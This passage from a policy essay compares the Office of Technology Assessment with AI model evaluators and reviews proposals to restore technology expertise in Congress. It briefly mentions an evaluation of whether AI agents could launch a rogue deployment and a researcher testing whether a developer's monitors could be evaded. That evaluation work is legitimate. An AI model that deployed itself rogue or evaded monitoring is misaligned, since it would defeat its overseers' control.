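OTA and AI evaluators also set out to answer different questions. OTA's field was technology assessment, and *Building a 21st Century Congress* (Miesen and Manley, 2021) presents it as policy analysis more than technical analysis. The report quotes a 1969 National Academy of Sciences book that helped define the field, which described the subject of technology assessment as "human behavior and institutions."

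The 1972 act similarly required OTA to identify a technology's probable effects, look for other ways of reaching the same goal, and compare the effects of each. OTA did this in its missile defense studies alongside the technical work. It examined whether the United States would be safer if both superpowers had defenses, what would happen to the ABM Treaty, and whether making American missiles more mobile would be a cheaper way to complicate a Soviet attack.

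Evaluators of AI models seldom address questions like these. In its May 2026 report, METR examined whether agents inside four companies could start a rogue deployment. It did not study whether the public should want companies to run so many agents, who would gain from their work, or who would pay if one caused damage. Those questions were outside METR's task, and answering them properly would have required economists, lawyers and representatives of the affected groups.

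OTA had no laboratory and never measured the behavior of a working system. It could not try to get past a developer's monitors, as a METR researcher did at Anthropic, or replay an incident with one detail changed, as the UK AI Security Institute did.

| | OTA's missile defense studies | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A proposed program and its effects on the country | A particular model and its safeguards |
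| Typical question | Would this defense make the United States safer than the alternatives? | What can this model do, and what will it do? |
| Main evidence | Documents, calculations and expert judgment | Repeated tests, logs and the model's written reasoning |
| Usual result | Findings and policy options | Measurements and a judgment of risk |

A proposal now circulating in Congress needs both kinds of work. According to *I Want My OTA*, AI companies' lobbyists have been promoting draft bills, including one that would let officials block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

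An evaluator could help apply such a law by testing whether a model gives useful instructions for a serious attack. But no test can show whether 50 is the right threshold. A technology assessment could examine who would suffer the harms below that threshold, and whether "imminent" would exclude a danger that is unlikely in any given month but enormous if it occurs. It could then compare the bill with alternatives, such as a lower threshold or a requirement that the company prove its model safe.

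The two kinds of work overlap. OTA's 1988 chapter on software was a technical judgment about one proposed system, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues want would examine companies as well as models. Both kinds also involve value judgments. Richard Sclove, a researcher cited by the Congressional Research Service, wrote that OTA sometimes contributed to the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Someone has to decide which effects count and how to frame the choices. An AI evaluator makes a similar decision when choosing, for example, to test whether a model helps with biological weapons before testing it for bias in hiring.

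### Three ways to rebuild expertise in Congress

The most direct proposal is to bring OTA back. On October 29, 2026, five members of the House introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte is the only Republican among them. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) quotes the lead sponsor, Mark Takano, saying that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future."

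Under the proposal described in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry.

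The one-year posts would bring in people who know the latest technology but would also create a conflict of interest. An engineer who expects to return to an AI company in a few months has a reason not to offend it. OTA had this problem with its advisory panels and left the conclusions to its permanent staff, which would be a sensible rule for the new office too.

A second proposal would strengthen GAO, which set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019. Transformer says the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, and Duffany reports that GAO has published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. But no law guarantees the team's existence. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) outlines a bill that would authorize the team for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. The team would write short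 memos as well as full assessments, provide classified briefings on request, and tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could cover.

The same commission, which Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, has also drafted a bill for a new, smaller office. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, 2026) would establish a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor with a renewable five-year term. The leaders of the two chambers would choose the advisor from six candidates, three from the Congressional Research Service and three from GAO's technology team, and the deputy would come from the other agency. The office would provide assessments on request, help committees recruit experts, and hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. Congress would have to watch those briefings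 closely, because it already hears a great deal from technology companies.

Graves and Schuman had favored having GAO do most of OTA's old work, especially on federal programs, while a small new office looked further ahead at emerging technologies. In March, Wilson (2026) proposed to a House subcommittee a body called C-TECH, which would instead help Congress cope with AI's effects on its own operations, including the volume of messages from constituents.

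None of the three main proposals would give Congress its own laboratory for testing frontier models. If the revived OTA kept the 1972 ban on test facilities, it could try out a public chatbot but would have to rely on outside evaluators for more demanding tests. The draft for the advisor's office would require executive agencies to disclose information on request unless the law prohibited it, but does not extend that requirement to private companies. OTA's board had broader powers on paper, since the 1972 act does not limit its subpoenas to government records. A revived board with the same authority could try to subpoena an AI company's internal documents, though the company would probably challenge the subpoena in court.

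### Objections and prospects

The oldest objection to reviving OTA is that it would duplicate existing work, and GAO itself raises it. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the agency could meet "almost any congressional S&T need." GAO has an interest in saying so, because a revived OTA would compete with it for work and money. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* replies that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs and that the Congressional Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress. The new office would work only on technology, providing both quick answers and long studies.

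GAO's work is also vulnerable to politics. A 2025 House Republican spending bill would have cut its budget by about half, and the head of GAO warned that he would have to reduce investment in science and technology. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator who served on OTA's board, argued in 1995 that GAO lacked a board like OTA's, drawn equally from both parties, to oversee its studies. Miesen and Manley suggested adding a similar body to GAO's technology team.

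Funding is a more awkward subject for supporters. The new bill doesn't specify an amount, and the most recent request for a revived OTA was $6 million. OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's dollars. That is about $315,000 for each of the 143 permanent employees it was allowed, including contractors and other expenses. At that rate, $6 million would support about 19 people. Graves told Transformer that an equivalent office today would need closer to $100 million.

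A staff of nineteen would struggle to meet the two-week deadline. The 2019 version of the bill would have let any member of Congress request an assessment, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. If the new office followed that rule and each of the 535 members made one request a year, it would receive about ten a week. The staff could answer them only briefly and would have little time left for the long studies that made OTA's reputation.

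They would also have trouble recruiting, because Congress cannot match what AI companies pay. The British government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay for this reason. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that a congressional office could manage without people at the cutting edge of AI, provided its staff knew much more than the average legislator. That is probably true for explaining policy options, but it is less convincing for checking a company's claims about its newest model, because few people know enough to do that and most of them work for AI companies.

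The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), though supportive, argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. The office had earned trust by keeping its board at a distance from hiring and the choice of panels, but most legislators did not find its work relevant to their own. Graves and Schuman say that OTA received many more requests than it could handle. Both accounts can be right, because most members could not request a study themselves. Committee chairs kept OTA busy, while hundreds of other members had no particular reason to defend it in 1995.

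Letting every member ask questions would give more of them a reason to protect the office, but it could also weaken the trust that OTA built. Two weeks is too short to convene a panel of opposing experts or get a thorough outside review, and one hasty mistake on a partisan subject could revive the old charges of bias. The office could reduce this risk by clearly labeling quick answers, limiting them to explanation, and leaving contested judgments for its longer studies.

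Support in Congress has been limited. Duffany counts 51 cosponsors for the 2019 bill, 31 for the next version and 11 for the one after that, with only one Republican among them. Obernolte's support therefore helps, especially since he also co-wrote the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft law for frontier models. In the Senate, Thom Tillis, a Republican who had twice introduced a companion bill, did not plan to do so again.

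The commission released its two drafts in July 2026 and was looking for members of Congress to introduce the bill on GAO's technology team. Will reported on the bill to revive OTA at the beginning of November. If Congress does not pass that bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
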